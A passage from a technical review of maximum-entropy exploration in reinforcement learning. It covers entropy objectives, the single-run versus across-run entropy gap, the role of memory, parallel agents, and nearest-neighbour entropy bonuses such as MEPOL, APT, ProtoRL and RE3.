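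The leading term in RegEntGame's bound grows linearly with S, whereas gathering enough data to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward revealed later takes at least on the order of L³S²A/ε² episodes. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that maximizing entropy is the easier problem. This holds when ε is small enough for the leading term to dominate, which can require an extremely small ε. In an environment with 31 states and 20 steps per episode, for example, RegEntGame's bound is better than EntGame's only for ε below about 10⁻⁸.

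Tiapkin and colleagues also define the objective differently. They add up the entropies of the state-action distributions at each step of the episode, whereas Hazan and colleagues average the distributions over time and take the entropy of the result. Over a ten-step episode, an agent that always moves forward through the ten-state corridor visits every state equally often, so its time-averaged distribution has an entropy of log 10. But the time step determines its state, so the entropy at each step is zero.

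For their main test, Tiapkin and colleagues used a chain of 31 states in which each move has a 10% chance of going the wrong way. They pooled the visits from all steps, so in this test EntGame optimized the time-averaged objective. Of the policies they compared over 100,000 samples, the exact maximum-entropy policy, computed with a convex solver, covered the states most evenly. A policy that maximized the entropy of the whole path acted almost at random. They prove that in a deterministic environment, acting uniformly at random maximizes path entropy.

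Nobody had proved the minimum number of episodes the problem requires. Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture that a number proportional to 1/ε could also be enough for visitation entropy.

### Computing the policy without rollouts

All these methods run policies to see which states they visit. *A Value-Based Approach to Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026), the published version of *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, avoids these rollouts by computing the policy directly from the transition probabilities. Its algorithm, EVE ("eigenvector-based exploration"), maximizes the long-run entropy of state-action pairs.

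EVE begins with an easier problem, in which the agent is penalized for deviating from a reference policy π₀. Earlier work showed how to solve this problem for any fixed reward, using a matrix that combines the transitions, π₀ and the reward. The matrix has two leading eigenvectors, u and v. The best policy chooses actions in proportion to π₀(a|s)u(s,a), and its long-run distribution is d(s,a) = u(s,a)v(s,a).

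Adamczyk and colleagues set the reward to −log(u·v), so that it automatically matches the distribution it produces. They then eliminate v and are left with an update for u alone. When the penalty has a weight of 1, the update is

u(s,a) ← √( Σ P(s′,a′|s,a) u(s′,a′) / Σ P(s,a|s̄,ā)/u(s̄,ā) ),

where P is the probability of moving from one state-action pair to another under π₀. The numerator runs over the pairs that can come next, and the denominator over the pairs that can come before.

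A corridor shortened to three states shows how this works. Initially, u = 1 everywhere and π₀ chooses each of the two actions with probability 50%. Four of the six state-action pairs lead back to the first state, one leads to the second, and one leads to the third. The first update therefore lowers u to 0.71 for both actions in the first state and raises it to 1.41 in the other two states. The second update raises u for actions that lead to the second or third state relative to those that lead back to the first. The probability of going forward from the first or second state is then 59%, up from 50%.

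Once u converges, the algorithm makes the resulting policy the new π₀ and starts again. This gradually removes the effect of the penalty, and Adamczyk and colleagues prove that replacing π₀ this way never lowers the entropy. EVE also produces a single policy, so it doesn't have to store a growing mixture of policies.

The convergence proof for u applies to a modified update that uses m steps forward and back, where m is large enough that every pair can lead to every other in exactly m steps. The preprint by Adamczyk and colleagues stated the theorem for the one-step update, but the published version reports only that this update also converges in practice.

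The method requires a deterministic environment in which every state-action pair can be reached from every other. The agent must also know or learn where each action leads and which pairs lead into each state. Extending the method to random transitions would require an additional loop.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE in one small grid world, where stepping off a cliff returns the agent to the start. Over five initializations, EVE reached a higher entropy in fewer updates than the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues and several versions of soft Q-learning, a method that rewards action entropy. They wrote in the preprint that EVE nearly reached the upper bound on entropy, the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs, and in the published version that it reached this bound. The result shows that the computation is efficient when the dynamics are given, but it doesn't test exploration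 of an unknown environment.

### Rewarding the entropy of the future

For large environments, many methods estimate the density of visits from distances between sampled states, usually drawn from fresh runs of the current policy. *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2026) changes the objective so that an agent can learn from stored experience, including data from earlier policies. The reward for taking action a in state s is the entropy of the features the agent will visit afterwards, with later visits discounted. A feature can be any chosen aspect of the state or action, such as the agent's position.

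This future distribution is a recursive mixture of the features at the next step, with weight 1 − γ, and the future distribution from that step onward, with weight γ. Each application of the recursion multiplies any error by at most γ, so for a fixed policy the estimates converge to a single answer. In practice, a neural network learns the distribution from short stretches of stored experience and uses its own predictions for the rest of the future.

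Bolland and colleagues also relate the new objective to ordinary visitation entropy. The average entropy of several distributions never exceeds the entropy of their average, so the average future entropy is a lower bound on the entropy of d if the future distributions average to d. Discounting and the choice of starting state can make that average differ from d, in which case the theorem includes a correction term that weakens the bound. The difference disappears as γ approaches 1, if a long-run distribution exists. These results do not guarantee that the learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest entropy.

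The experiments compared SAC with this reward against plain SAC and a version that rewards rarely visited positions, using six training runs per result. The agents moved through small grid worlds with walls, and the features were their positions. Learning became unstable when γ was close to 1, and both visitation rewards needed an additional action-entropy bonus. Training left out some corrections for the age of the stored data, so the estimates of future positions partly reflected earlier policies. When a task reward was added, neither visitation reward significantly improved final performance under the best settings.

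Without a task reward, the results depended on whether the researchers measured coverage across runs or within each run. In worlds with random starting positions, even plain SAC covered the grid well across runs, because its runs started in different places. In several other worlds, the agent rewarded for visiting rare positions reached the highest entropy across runs. The future-entropy agent came close and learned faster, while plain SAC did poorly. Within individual runs, the future-entropy agent usually covered the most ground. The rare-position agent sometimes caught up or slightly overtook it by the end of training, notably where every run began in the same place.

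## What changes when coverage must be achieved in a single run?

A cart stands in front of two doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. A coin flip decides which one it enters. Averaged over many runs, the cart spends half its time in each room, so the long-run entropy is log 2 = 0.69 nats, the most that two rooms allow. But in any one run it visits only one room, so the entropy of its visits is zero.

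Let d_run be the share of time the agent spends in each state during one particular run, so that d is the average of d_run over all runs. The across-run entropy is H(d), the entropy of this average, and it is what Hazan and colleagues maximize. The single-run entropy is E[H(d_run)], which averages the entropies of the separate runs. It can never exceed the across-run entropy, because entropy is concave. The gap is

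H(d) − E[H(d_run)] = E[KL(d_run‖d)],

which measures how far a typical run differs from the average. For the coin-flipping cart, it is log 2.

The gap can also be large for mixtures, which use one policy per run. In the earlier example of a hub with two side rooms, the mixture after two rounds has an across-run entropy of 1.090, close to the maximum. But in 36% of its runs the cart waits in one side room forever, so the single-run entropy is only 0.66.

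### When the gap closes

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) showed in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that the two objectives agree for long-run averages if, under each fixed policy, every run ends up in the same set of states and keeps returning to all of them. An endless run then visits every state in proportion to d. The building with nine rooms meets this condition, so a cart that picks doors at random reaches the full 1.73 nats in every endless run. The example with two locked rooms fails it because each run ends in one room or the other. Irreversible choices can therefore make the two objectives differ even when runs last forever.

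With discounting, the gap generally remains even if the agent can always return to earlier states, because the early steps of a run get most of the weight. Santos and colleagues added a little noise to three small environments so that any state could lead to any other. This closed the gap for long-run averages but not for discounted ones.

Pooling several runs also helps. Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap that shrinks as 1/K for K runs. If the cart flips its coin again for each run, the pooled visits have an average entropy of 0.35 nats for two runs and 0.64 for ten. A developer who gathers data from thousands of simulated runs can therefore mostly ignore the distinction, but someone who can do only one run on a real robot can't.

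### Why memory doesn't help across runs

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state alone. Hazan and colleagues take from a textbook by Martin Puterman a lemma that such policies are enough to maximize across-run entropy. Start with any policy, even one that consults its entire history, and let d(s,a) be the discounted share of time it spends in state s taking action a. Then the memoryless policy

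π′(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s)

has exactly the same d.

The proof uses the earlier equations that balance the time spent in each state against the flow into it. Replacing d(s,a) with π′(a|s)d(s) turns them into the equations for the state distribution of π′. Those equations have only one solution, so d(s) must equal that distribution. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) gives the corresponding result for fixed-length episodes, where the action probabilities may also have to depend on the time step.

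The construction preserves the long-run d but not what happens within each run. For the mixture with a single-run entropy of 0.66, it gives a policy that waits with probability 51% in the left room and 56% in the right, and otherwise returns to the hub. The cart now keeps moving among all three rooms, so every endless run reaches an entropy of 1.090.

### Why memory can help within a run

The same construction can also make single runs worse. Suppose the cart begins in the left or the right room with equal probability, and each episode lasts three time steps. A cart that remembers where it began can drive to the hub and then into the other room. It visits each room once, so every run has an entropy of log 3 ≈ 1.10.

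This cart leaves the hub by each door half the time, so the corresponding memoryless policy chooses each door with probability 1/2. Under that policy, the across-run entropy is still log 3, but the cart returns to the room it came from half the time, and those runs have an entropy of only 0.64. The single-run entropy is therefore 0.87, and no memoryless policy does better. Letting the policy depend on the time step wouldn't help, because the cart is in the hub at the second step wherever it began.

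Mutti and colleagues prove that there is always a deterministic policy with memory that maximizes single-run entropy. This is because, if the whole history counts as the state, the entropy of the visits becomes an ordinary reward that the agent receives at the end of the episode, and ordinary reward problems always have a deterministic solution.

They also prove that memoryless policies are strictly suboptimal whenever the best memoryless policy has to randomize. It randomizes because the right action depends on the history, which it doesn't have access to, so it sometimes takes the wrong action. If it picks the best action with probability p, it loses at least 1 − p times the difference in entropy between the best outcome and the next best. In the three-step example, that is half of 0.46, or 0.23 nats.

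The main illustration is an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough time to tour both. If it flips a fair coin whenever it is in the middle, it tours the same room twice in half its episodes. If moves never fail, the agent could use a clock instead of memory, going left at the first step and right at the step when it gets back. The agent needs memory when chance affects where it has been.

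Mutti and colleagues computed the best policies for two three-state environments and ran each policy 100 times. The memoryless policies could not use the time step. In a simplified version of the two rooms, with nine steps per episode, the agent with memory always followed an optimal path, while the memoryless agent chose at random in the middle and often did worse. The other environment was a chain with a hard-to-reach far end. Over ten steps, both agents were equally good at reaching that end, but only the agent with memory then evened out its visits to the other states.

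### How hard it is to find the best policy with memory

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With 43 states and ten steps, there can be up to 43¹⁰ histories, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. Mutti and colleagues prove that maximizing single-run entropy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. By contrast, standard solvers work well for maximizing entropy across runs in small, known environments.

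*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) extends the hardness result to discounted runs with a shorter proof. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. The agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to include it, and its objective is the squared difference between the sum of the numbers it includes and the target. Finding a policy that brings this difference to zero solves the subset-sum problem. The proof shows that single-run problems with convex objectives are hard in general, but because it uses a squared error, it doesn't address entropy specifically.

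Santos and colleagues show, however, that the current state and a running tally of discounted visits are enough, so an agent doesn't need to store its full history. There are as many possible tallies as histories, so the worst case is no easier, but a tally is simple to update.

The agent can also use Monte Carlo tree search to choose actions without computing a complete policy. At each step, it simulates many possible continuations from the current state and visit tally, then takes the action that looks best. Santos and colleagues ran 4,000 search iterations per step in three standard test environments: a slippery grid, a taxi task, and a car in a valley whose states are divided into a 10 by 10 grid. The scores below measure how uneven the visits were within a run, averaged over ten runs, so lower is better.

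| Method | Slippery grid | Taxi | Car in valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Best policy for across-run entropy | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Tree search with a tally | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The policy that is optimal across runs barely improves on random actions here, while the improvement from tree search is about 3 to 5.5 times as large. But tree search needs a simulator of the environment, and the tally becomes unwieldy when there are many states and actions.

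Mutti and colleagues suggest less demanding forms of memory, such as a window of recent states or a recurrent neural network, which carries a learned summary of the past from step to step. In their simplified two-room environment, remembering the last two states is enough.

### Dividing coverage among parallel agents

A team can divide the work in advance. If two carts face the two locked rooms, one can always go left and the other always right. Neither cart needs memory or randomness, and their pooled visits have an entropy of log 2 in every run, even though each cart's own entropy is zero.

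De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, train teams of this kind. Each of m agents acts in its own copy of the environment, and the objective is the expected entropy of their pooled visits after one run each. If dᵢ is the state distribution of agent i, averaged over its possible runs, and d_team is the average of these over the agents, then

H(d_team) = (1/m) Σ H(dᵢ) + (1/m) Σ KL(dᵢ‖d_team).

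The first term is the average entropy of the individual agents, and the second measures how much they differ. The second term is zero for identical agents and log m for m agents that never visit the same states, which is 1.79 nats for a team of six.

During training, all agents receive the entropy of their pooled visits as feedback. When that entropy is high, each agent updates its own policy to make the actions it took more likely. Because the agents have separate policies, they can specialize.

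De Paola and colleagues tested teams of two, four and six agents in two grid worlds, one with two rooms joined by a corridor and the other a maze. Each grid had 43 states. Runs lasted 8 steps in the rooms and 10 in the maze, so two agents in the rooms made only 16 visits in total, too few to cover all 43 states. They compared the teams with one memoryless policy trained on the pooled entropy of the same number of runs.

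Over five training runs per setting, the teams reached higher entropy and visited more distinct states, both when moves were reliable and when they sometimes failed. Each additional agent helped less than the one before, probably because the grids were small. De Paola and colleagues also used data from one run per agent to train another agent to reach a goal. It succeeded for many more goal positions than when trained on data from the single policy or random actions.

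The team members acted more deterministically than the single policy, which had to randomize to make its runs differ. This fits the argument of Mutti and colleagues. But the experiments didn't include a single agent that remembers its earlier runs and could cover a different part of the grid in each one, so they don't show that several agents are necessary.

The theoretical case for parallel agents is weaker. De Paola and colleagues claim that a parallel version of the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues converges faster, with N agents each adding a policy in every round. For S states, their theorem gives the required number of rounds as

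T ≥ (10βS/(Nε)) log(10B/ε).

Doubling the number of agents halves this bound. But the bound contains a factor of S that the single-agent bound lacks, so it is better only if there are more agents than states. For six agents and 43 states, it is about seven times worse.

The proof also assumes without justification that averaging over N agents reduces the error from the linear approximation. This needn't happen if all the agents choose the same policy, and nothing in the algorithm prevents that, because every agent plans for a reward computed from the same mixture. If a hundred carts all wait in the right room, they add the same policy to the mixture as one cart would.

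Another theorem bounds the number of samples needed to estimate a distribution's entropy. The bound is smaller when the entropy is very low, which suggests that the entropy of a specialized agent's state visits is easier to estimate. However, the theorem assumes independent samples, and successive states in a run depend on each other.

### When the agent can't see its state

A rescue robot searching unknown terrain has cameras and sensors but doesn't know its exact position. If it maximizes the entropy of its observations, it can do well by turning its camera in every direction while staying in place. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that varied observations don't guarantee broad coverage.

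A companion paper, *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024), examines when observation entropy is still a good substitute. With S for the state and X for the observation, it proves that

H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S),

where H(X|S) is the average entropy of the observation when the state is known, which is a measure of sensor noise. High observation entropy therefore guarantees high state entropy if the sensors are precise. If a sensor picks one of four readings at random in every state, both terms on the right are log 4 and the bound guarantees nothing. In the opposite extreme, every state produces the same reading, and all policies have an observation entropy of zero however much or little they explore.

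The agent can instead keep a belief, a probability for each state that it updates after every action and observation. Zamboni and colleagues draw one state from the belief at each step and maximize the entropy of these sampled states within a run. This rewards the agent for remaining uncertain, which they call the hallucination problem. For example, if a robot sits still in one of two identical rooms and believes each is equally likely, about half of the sampled states fall in each room. Their entropy is close to log 2, while the entropy of the states it actually visits is zero. To counter this, they subtract a penalty proportional to the entropy of the belief at each step.

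Zamboni and colleagues tested the methods in grids of 25 and 36 cells, with 16 training runs per setting. In some versions, the agent could see only which of four rooms it was in, or only whether it was on the left or right side. Maximizing observation entropy worked well when moves were reliable and sensor noise was small, but it worked less well as the observations became less informative. The belief method was less affected, and adding the penalty made it learn faster or reach a higher true entropy. Training on the true states in a simulator usually worked best, even though the finished policy had to act on beliefs alone. These tests used exact beliefs, which require a model of the environment. When they added random errors to the beliefs, the version with the penalty was also more robust.

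## How do deep agents estimate state entropy from nearest neighbours?

Counting visits works only if the agent returns to exactly the same state, which a robot with continuously varying joint angles almost never does. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SUN* that even approximate counts, such as pseudo-counts, are ineffective for camera images, because nearly every image is unique and the counts come out almost equal.

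Dividing the state space into cells is useful only when the space has few dimensions. Yang and colleagues measure coverage with 50 bins per dimension, which gives 2,500 cells for the position and speed of a car in a valley. For a simulated lunar lander with eight state variables, it would give 39 trillion. If an agent made a million visits, each to a different cell, the entropy would be 13.8 nats whether those cells were side by side or scattered across the whole space. For the lander, they therefore estimated entropy from the distances between visited states. Many deep reinforcement-learning agents use this kind of estimate as their training signal.

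### From distances to entropy

The estimator uses N sampled states, or particles, in a q-dimensional space. Each particle i has a ball around it that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, at distance Rᵢ. A large ball means that the particle lies in a sparse region.

To make this exact, let p be the density the particles come from and c the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 on a line, π in a plane). If p hardly varies inside the ball, the ball's share of the total probability is

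Pᵢ ≈ p(xᵢ) · c · Rᵢ^q.

The ball reaches k of the other particles, so Pᵢ should be about k/N. More precisely, for independent samples the expected value of log Pᵢ is ψ(k) − ψ(N), whatever p is. Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. Entropy is the average of −log p, so taking logarithms and averaging over all particles gives

H ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + log c + (q/N) Σ log Rᵢ.

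This is the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator from 1987. For fixed N, k and q, only the last term depends on where the particles are, so a larger average log distance means a higher estimated entropy.

The entropy of a continuous density depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres adds log 100 = 4.6 nats per dimension. Comparing the entropies of different policies is therefore meaningful only when their states are measured on the same scale.

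The estimator assumes that the samples are independent, come from a single density and fill a space of fixed dimension. Its bias then vanishes as N grows. Data from a reinforcement-learning agent break all of these assumptions:

- A robot can't move far in one step, so a state's nearest neighbour is often the state just before or after it. The distance then reflects the robot's speed more than the rarity of the place.
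- Stored experience mixes the visits of many past policies.
- States often lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the measurements that describe them.
- If an agent returns to exactly the same state, the distance is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

### Turning the estimate into a reward

The sum in the estimator has one term for each particle, so a visited state can receive its own term as a reward. Most methods drop the constants and add 1 to avoid the logarithm of zero:

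r = log(1 + distance to the k-th nearest neighbour).

Suppose a cart on a line has visited positions 0, 1, 2 and 10, and k = 1. The first three positions each have a neighbour at distance 1, so each gets a reward of log 2 = 0.69. Position 10 is 8 away from its nearest neighbour and gets log 9 = 2.20. If the cart now visits 10.5, the reward at 10 falls to log 1.5 = 0.41. The full entropy estimate also falls, from 3.05 to 2.50 nats, because the fifth visit makes the sample less even.

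Without the added 1, this is the earlier reward of −log d(s) in another form, since log Rᵢ equals −log p(xᵢ)/q plus a constant. The 1 makes the reward depend on scale. If all the positions were a hundred times closer together, the rewards at 2 and 10 would be 0.01 and 0.077, nearly proportional to the distances. The agent would then maximize average distance instead of average log distance, and a few remote states would have more weight.

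### MEPOL: spreading the current policy's own visits

MEPOL ("maximum entropy policy optimization"), from 2021, uses the estimator without turning it into a reward. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, maximize the entropy of the finite-horizon d, averaged over T steps. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes of T steps and keep the visited states as particles.
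2. For a slightly different policy, weight each particle by how much more or less likely that policy is to take the actions that led there.
3. Estimate the new policy's entropy from the weighted particles, and change the policy in the direction that raises the estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimated KL divergence between the old and new state distributions exceeds a limit, then discard the particles and collect new ones.

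The weighted estimate replaces k/N with the combined weight of a particle's k neighbours. The limit in step 4 is necessary because very unequal weights make the estimate unreliable.

Mutti and colleagues compared MEPOL with random actions and with the method of Hazan and colleagues, using eight runs each. As a check, they divided two state variables into a grid and computed the entropy across its cells. For the four-legged Ant, this entropy was 3.67 with MEPOL, 1.92 with Hazan's method and 1.86 with random actions. These values are equivalent to visiting about 39, 7 and 6 cells equally often. Hazan's method was at some disadvantage because they drew a new policy from its mixture at every step instead of once per run, though they report that drawing once did worse.

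The choice of T also mattered. In a grid world with four rooms, a policy trained with T = 200 steps explored poorly when it ran for longer, because it had specialized in places that were quick to reach.

MEPOL measured the Euclidean distance between states using chosen variables, such as the Ant's position and orientation. Mutti and colleagues expected images to need a better distance measure.

### APT and ProtoRL: distances between learned features

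In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) train an agent from images with APT ("active pre-training"). The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, a large memory from which it learns repeatedly. At each update, it draws a random minibatch from the buffer, and an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called features. The encoder learns to give similar features to two randomly shifted and recoloured copies of the same image, and different features to different images. Each state's reward is the logarithm of 1 plus the average of the distances to its k nearest neighbours in the minibatch, each raised to the power q. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximizes this reward.

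In their main test, Liu and Abbeel let agents play each of 26 Atari games for 250 million steps without a score, then for 100,000 steps (under two hours of play) with the score as the reward. APT's median over the games, averaged over ten runs, was 47.5% on a scale where random play is 0% and an expert human is 100%. The same learning algorithm without pre-training reached 26.8%. APT beat the human score in 7 of the 26 games, and in 12 of the full set of 57.

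The 2021 results were good for so little training with the game score, but they don't isolate the effect of the entropy reward. VISR, a pre-training method without that reward, had a much lower median of 9.5% but a higher mean, 128% against APT's 70%. Two smaller tests give more direct evidence about the reward. APT's median fell to 20.8% when it used randomly chosen particles instead of nearest neighbours. In Ms. Pac-Man, APT visited nearly 27 times as many distinct states of the game's memory as an agent rewarded only for staying alive.

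Liu and Abbeel also pre-trained agents for five million steps on simulated robots that walk, run or hop. Over three runs per task, APT did better on every task than training from scratch or pre-training with a count bonus.

Searching only a minibatch makes the reward noisy. In the cart example, if the minibatch contains position 10 but omits 10.5, the reward at 10 jumps from 0.41 back to 2.20. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) reduced this noise with ProtoRL. This algorithm learns 512 prototypes, which are the centres of clusters in the feature space, and keeps four candidate states for each. The reward is the distance from a new state to its k-th nearest candidate, without a logarithm. Every cluster supplies candidates, so a rarely visited region always has some nearby.

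ProtoRL measures how far a state is from an evenly spaced summary of past experience. Its rewards varied less than with random candidate neighbours. However, the candidates no longer reflect how often the agent visited each region, so the distances don't provide the estimate of visit density that the original formula requires.

Yarats and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps without a task and 500,000 with one, with ten runs per task. ProtoRL beat APT on all eight of the main control tasks. APT had a tenth of the pre-training that Liu and Abbeel had given it on simulated robots, so the comparison mainly shows that ProtoRL learns faster.

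### RE3: a random encoder that never changes

*State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) simplified the method further. Its algorithm, RE3, passes each image through a convolutional neural network with random weights, which it never trains. Even random weights tend to give similar images similar features. The agent stores the features in its replay buffer, so it computes them only once. It looks for neighbours in the whole buffer instead of a minibatch. The reward is log(1 + distance), usually added to a task reward.

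On a simulated running robot that earned reward only for moving fast enough, RE3 reached an average score of 602 over five runs, while two standard algorithms without the bonus failed. In a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, RE3 scored 0.49 after 2.4 million steps. An agent given a bonus for prediction errors scored 0.20, and the underlying algorithm alone scored almost nothing.

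Seo and colleagues also tested whether an agent that spreads out in random-feature space visits more varied physical states. They pre-trained a one-legged robot from images, then estimated entropy from its true positions and velocities. Over three runs, RE3 had higher entropy than versions with learned encoders.

This seems to conflict with a test by Liu and Abbeel, in which a fixed random encoder lowered APT's median Atari score from 47.5% to 33.2%. But the Atari score also depends on what the agent learned during a much longer pre-training phase, so it doesn't measure coverage directly. The choice of encoder changes the objective, because it determines which states count as similar.

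### When there is also a task

An agent with a task reward spends more time in valuable states as it learns. Those states become common in its experience, so an entropy bonus rewards it for leaving them. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) address this by comparing each state only with states of similar value. A state's value is the task reward the agent expects from that state onward.

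They define the distance between two particles as the larger of their distance in state space and their difference in value. If a state just beyond a gap is 0.5 away from a state in front of it, but their values differ by 3, their distance is 3. A crowd of visits in front of the gap therefore no longer lowers the bonus beyond it. The reward is

r = ψ(n + 1)/q + log ε,

where ε is twice the distance to the k-th neighbour, and n is the number of particles in the batch whose value is closer than that neighbour's. The first term is there because the objective is the entropy of states *given* their value, which is the joint entropy of states and values minus the entropy of the values.

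In a grid world where the agent must pass through a gap in a lava barrier, this bonus led to an 88.8% success rate after 100,000 steps, compared with 13.9% for the ordinary entropy bonus (16 runs each). In a similar world with a narrow crossing, agents with the ordinary bonus kept exploring the near side even after they had reached the goal several times. The ordinary bonus also slowed learning on a walking task that already gave frequent rewards. Until the agent finds some task reward, though, the two bonuses work the same way.

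### Replacing stored states with cluster centres

Nedergaard and Cook (2022), in *k-Means Maximum Entropy Exploration*, avoid searching through stored states altogether. Their agent summarizes its experience with a fixed number of cluster centres, and each new state pulls the closest centre toward it. They prove that, under idealized conditions, the average log distance from each centre to the nearest other centre gives an approximate lower bound on entropy, after a correction for unequal cluster sizes. The reward for a state is the amount by which it raises this measure. (In practice they replace the logarithm with a square root, which is better behaved at small distances.)

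The amount of computation grows with the number of clusters instead of the number of stored states. But successive states are similar enough to make the clusters unstable, so the agent has to shuffle its experience and update the centres in batches. On six control tasks with sparse rewards, the method did better than RE3 on two tasks where the underlying algorithm alone never found a reward. No method made much progress with a humanoid robot.

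### Whose visits are spread out?

| Method | What a state is compared with | Where distances are measured | What the method spreads out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | States from the latest episodes | Chosen state variables | The current policy's visits |
| APT | A random minibatch from the buffer | Learned features | Past experience |
| ProtoRL | Candidates balanced across clusters | Learned features | Past experience, with rare regions overweighted |
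| RE3 | The whole buffer | Fixed random features | Past experience |
| Value-conditional | States of similar value in a batch | State variables or features | Past experience at each level of value |
| k-means | Cluster centres | State variables | Recent experience |

Only MEPOL directly targets the entropy of the current policy's state distribution d. This matters if someone wants to use the final policy and not just the data. With the other methods, the policy can keep moving towards whichever region is currently rare, as the cart with two side rooms did earlier. The buffer then ends up evenly spread even though the policy covers only part of the space at any given time.

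Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, argue that methods whose reward depends on a changing buffer, encoder or density model may discover many states and still end with a policy confined to a small region. Their alternative, ROVER, learns a model of the transitions, uses it to predict the policy's discounted state distribution d, and minimizes the average similarity between two states drawn from d. It doesn't use nearest neighbours. In small grid worlds and image-based navigation tasks, ROVER covered the space more evenly than standard reward-free methods.

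### Results in 2025 and 2026

Nearest-neighbour bonuses are still used, often as one part of a larger method. For example, *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds a bonus like RE3's, computed from fixed features, to an agent that learns by imitation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) tested combinations of four exploration bonuses in grid worlds and video games. Ten of the sixteen best combinations included RE3, and twelve included NGU, which also measures novelty by nearest neighbours but clears part of its memory after every episode. The paper recommends using the two together, partly because RE3 takes little compute. Adding more bonuses didn't always help.

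RE3 did worse on its own in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (Park and Lee, 2026). Park and Lee added several bonuses to the same algorithm, SAC, and trained it five times per task on simulated robots with sparse or delayed rewards. When a two-legged robot earned reward only for getting far from its start, RE3 and the other established bonuses failed, while Park and Lee's own method reached an average score of 706.

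Their method uses RE3's estimator to measure novelty, but it rewards states from which some actions lead to much more novel states than others. These states lie at the edge of the explored region. Replacing RE3's estimator with a prediction-error measure made the results slightly worse. On these tasks, the weakness seems to come more from rewarding novelty directly than from how RE3 estimates it.

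### Choosing k and the size of the bonus

A small k makes the reward respond quickly to new visits but also noisy. In the cart example with k = 2, the reward at position 10 is still 2.20 after the visit to 10.5, because the second-nearest neighbour is 8 away. It would fall only after a third visit nearby. With a larger k, the k-th neighbour can also lie beyond the states visited just before and after a given state, which are close only because the agent was passing through.

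The choice of k seems to matter little in practice. Seo and colleagues found similar results for values of k from 1 to 9, and Mutti and colleagues saw little or no sensitivity to k. Liu and Abbeel average over all k neighbours to make the estimate more stable.

The weight of the bonus matters much more. In the grid world with a narrow crossing, Kim and colleagues got good results from the ordinary entropy bonus with a weight of 0.005. The agent failed the task when the weight was ten times larger and learned more slowly when it was ten times smaller.

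Liu and Abbeel divide the bonus by its running average, which keeps its typical size constant as the buffer fills and distances shrink. This suits an agent without a task, but one with a task should eventually stop exploring, so Seo and colleagues reduce the bonus's weight over time. Kim and colleagues found that this reduction did little for the ordinary bonus in their control tasks. Ashlag and colleagues instead discount future bonuses more heavily than task rewards, which helped prevent too much exploration when episodes continued after the agent had completed the task.

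### Rewards that change during training

Like −log d(s), these bonuses change as the agent learns, so its estimates of future rewards go out of date. A learned encoder makes this worse because the distance between the same two states also changes during training.

APT and RE3 recompute the reward each time they draw a state from the buffer, so the agent doesn't learn from outdated values. RE3's fixed encoder also keeps the distance between any two states constant. MEPOL has no reward to go out of date, but it has to collect fresh data after every round.

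Yang and colleagues instead use novelty to choose a goal, and train the agent to reach whatever goal it is given. The reward for reaching a particular goal stays fixed as the choice of goals changes. They measure novelty by counting the stored states within a fixed radius of each state, and update these counts whenever a new state arrives. Looking up a count is then immediate, but adding a state still requires comparing it with the whole buffer.

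### Cost and bias in many dimensions

Comparing 512 states with a buffer of a million takes 512 million distance calculations, while comparing them only with each other takes about 131,000. The larger search is practical for RE3 because its features are short and it never trains the encoder. On one hopping task, RE3 used about half as much neural-network computation as a version with a learned encoder, though this figure excludes the neighbour search.

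More computation doesn't remove the bias that comes from having many dimensions. The derivation assumed that the density hardly varies inside each ball, which requires close neighbours, and the number of samples needed to keep neighbours close grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the 24 variables that Mutti and colleagues used with the humanoid robot, halving the typical distance between neighbours would take about 17 million times as many samples.

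An agent can still learn from a biased estimate if the estimate ranks policies correctly. Nedergaard and Cook tested their cluster-based measure on random walks with different amounts of spread, and it ranked them correctly even in 64 dimensions, although it converged slowly. Units can also distort the ranking, because a variable with a large numerical range dominates the Euclidean distance. Yang and colleagues therefore rescale every variable to a common spread before measuring distances. The most common remedy is to use fewer dimensions, either by choosing a few variables or by compressing observations with an encoder, but the agent then has no incentive to vary anything the remaining dimensions leave out.

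## How does the choice of representation decide what counts as coverage?

An agent that maximizes state entropy needs a representation, an encoding of observations in which it counts states or measures distances. The agent spreads its visits over whatever that encoding distinguishes, so two agents that maximize the same entropy formula in the same building can spend their time in different rooms if their encodings differ.

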